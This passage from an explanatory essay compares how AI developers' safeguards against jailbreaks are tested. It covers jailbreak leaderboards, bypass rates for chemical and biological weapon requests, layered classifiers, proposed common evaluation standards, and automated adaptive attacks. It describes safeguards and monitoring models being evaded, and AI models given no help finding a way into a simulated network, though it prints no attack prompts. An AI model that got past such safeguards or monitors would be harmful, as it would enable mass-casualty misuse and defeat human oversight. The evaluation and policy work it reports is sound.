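None of the attacks adapted to the model under test, so the leaderboard works like a very large fixed list of attacks. It can show that a model is weak, but it gives much less evidence that a model is strong. Other work by FAR.AI supports this conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, a profile of the organisation's chief executive, says that FAR.AI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer. The profile also says that FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release, so it works with one of the companies it ranks.

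For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that month, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict the zeros on the leaderboard, but they show that even strong safeguards sometimes fail.

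### Whether layering explains the difference

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic put its Constitutional Classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence that July. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in these tests for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

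But the models also differ in their training, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have spent more on safeguards or hired more people to attack them. Filters trained on public techniques should also do well against those techniques. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the universal jailbreaks for biology disappeared while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose, which suggests that effort in a particular area matters.

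Comparing the same model with and without its defensive layers gives better evidence. Anthropic's first classifiers did well in such a comparison, but the company chose the automated attacks itself. An outside tester would need the developer's permission to switch layers off, and would then have to let the attackers adapt to each version.

### Proposals for a common test

Several organisations want developers to report results in a form that outsiders can compare. They propose to measure different things.

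A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets it to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors already use. FAR.AI stresses that a model that passes may still be insecure, and plans to add harder attacks over time.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to testing a whole system. It recommends that developers publish false refusal rates, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how capable the model remains when they do. Developers would report separately on each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards in a public chatbot and in a service for approved researchers. GovAI also notes that current tests mostly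 leave out access controls and monitoring. For the garden-centre chatbot, these omissions would include account suspensions and phone verification, which provide much of its protection.

Other proposals deal with scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. It tests commercial models through their makers' services but runs downloadable models without separate safety classifiers, so its ranking partly compares layered systems with bare models. This reflects the options an attacker has, but it doesn't show how safe a downloadable model would be behind an operator's safeguards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes the "Resilience Gap", which measures how much less safely a model behaves under attack.

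The Frontier Model Forum wants to grade jailbreaks on a scale based on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Software companies have long used a similar scale to decide which security flaws to fix first. A plain success rate gives a swear word and a working weapon design equal weight if the grader marks both as successes.

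Any public test risks becoming another fixed list that developers train against. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its test questions private and collecting new attacks through contests. The operator would still need to run its own adaptive tests, because a common test can't be tailored to the filters each operator has installed.

### Reasons for hope and for doubt

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has studied attacks on AI systems for about a decade and was until recently pessimistic about stopping determined misuse. He now thinks that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, host Nathan Labenz summarises Gleave's reasons. Developers can now monitor a model's reasoning and, in several ways, its internal activations. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed have also done well against requests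 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

However, each monitor is another model that an attacker can try to fool, and the three reviews mostly describe designers who wrongly thought their new kind of signal would be an exception. The results from OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence because they concern complete systems in real use, but many of them come from attacks that did not adapt.

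Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was more sceptical when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026. He acknowledged that jailbreaking was getting harder, but said, "Every time we did safeguard testing, we jailbroke the model." His remark predates the July leaderboard, so it is not a direct reply to Gleave. Their views are also compatible, because a safeguard that experts can always break with enough work may still stop nearly everyone else. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

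It also depends on expert work staying scarce. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. Five years later, automated search succeeded in most of the cases Nasr and colleagues gave it, though people still did better. AI has since become much better at security research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, without help, found a way into a simulated company network where nobody had planted one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the target was a computer network, not a guard around a chatbot. Even so, the result is a reason to expect that software will soon do much of the analysis an adaptive attack requires, which would lower the cost to break for attackers who lack expertise.

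Defenders can use the same tools. An operator that once paid for one expert test a year could run an automated adaptive attack after every update. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to run such attacks during training. This helps most when the defender can search for weaknesses longer than the attacker and fix them before release, and least when anyone can download the model, because attackers can then search on their own machines for as long as they like.
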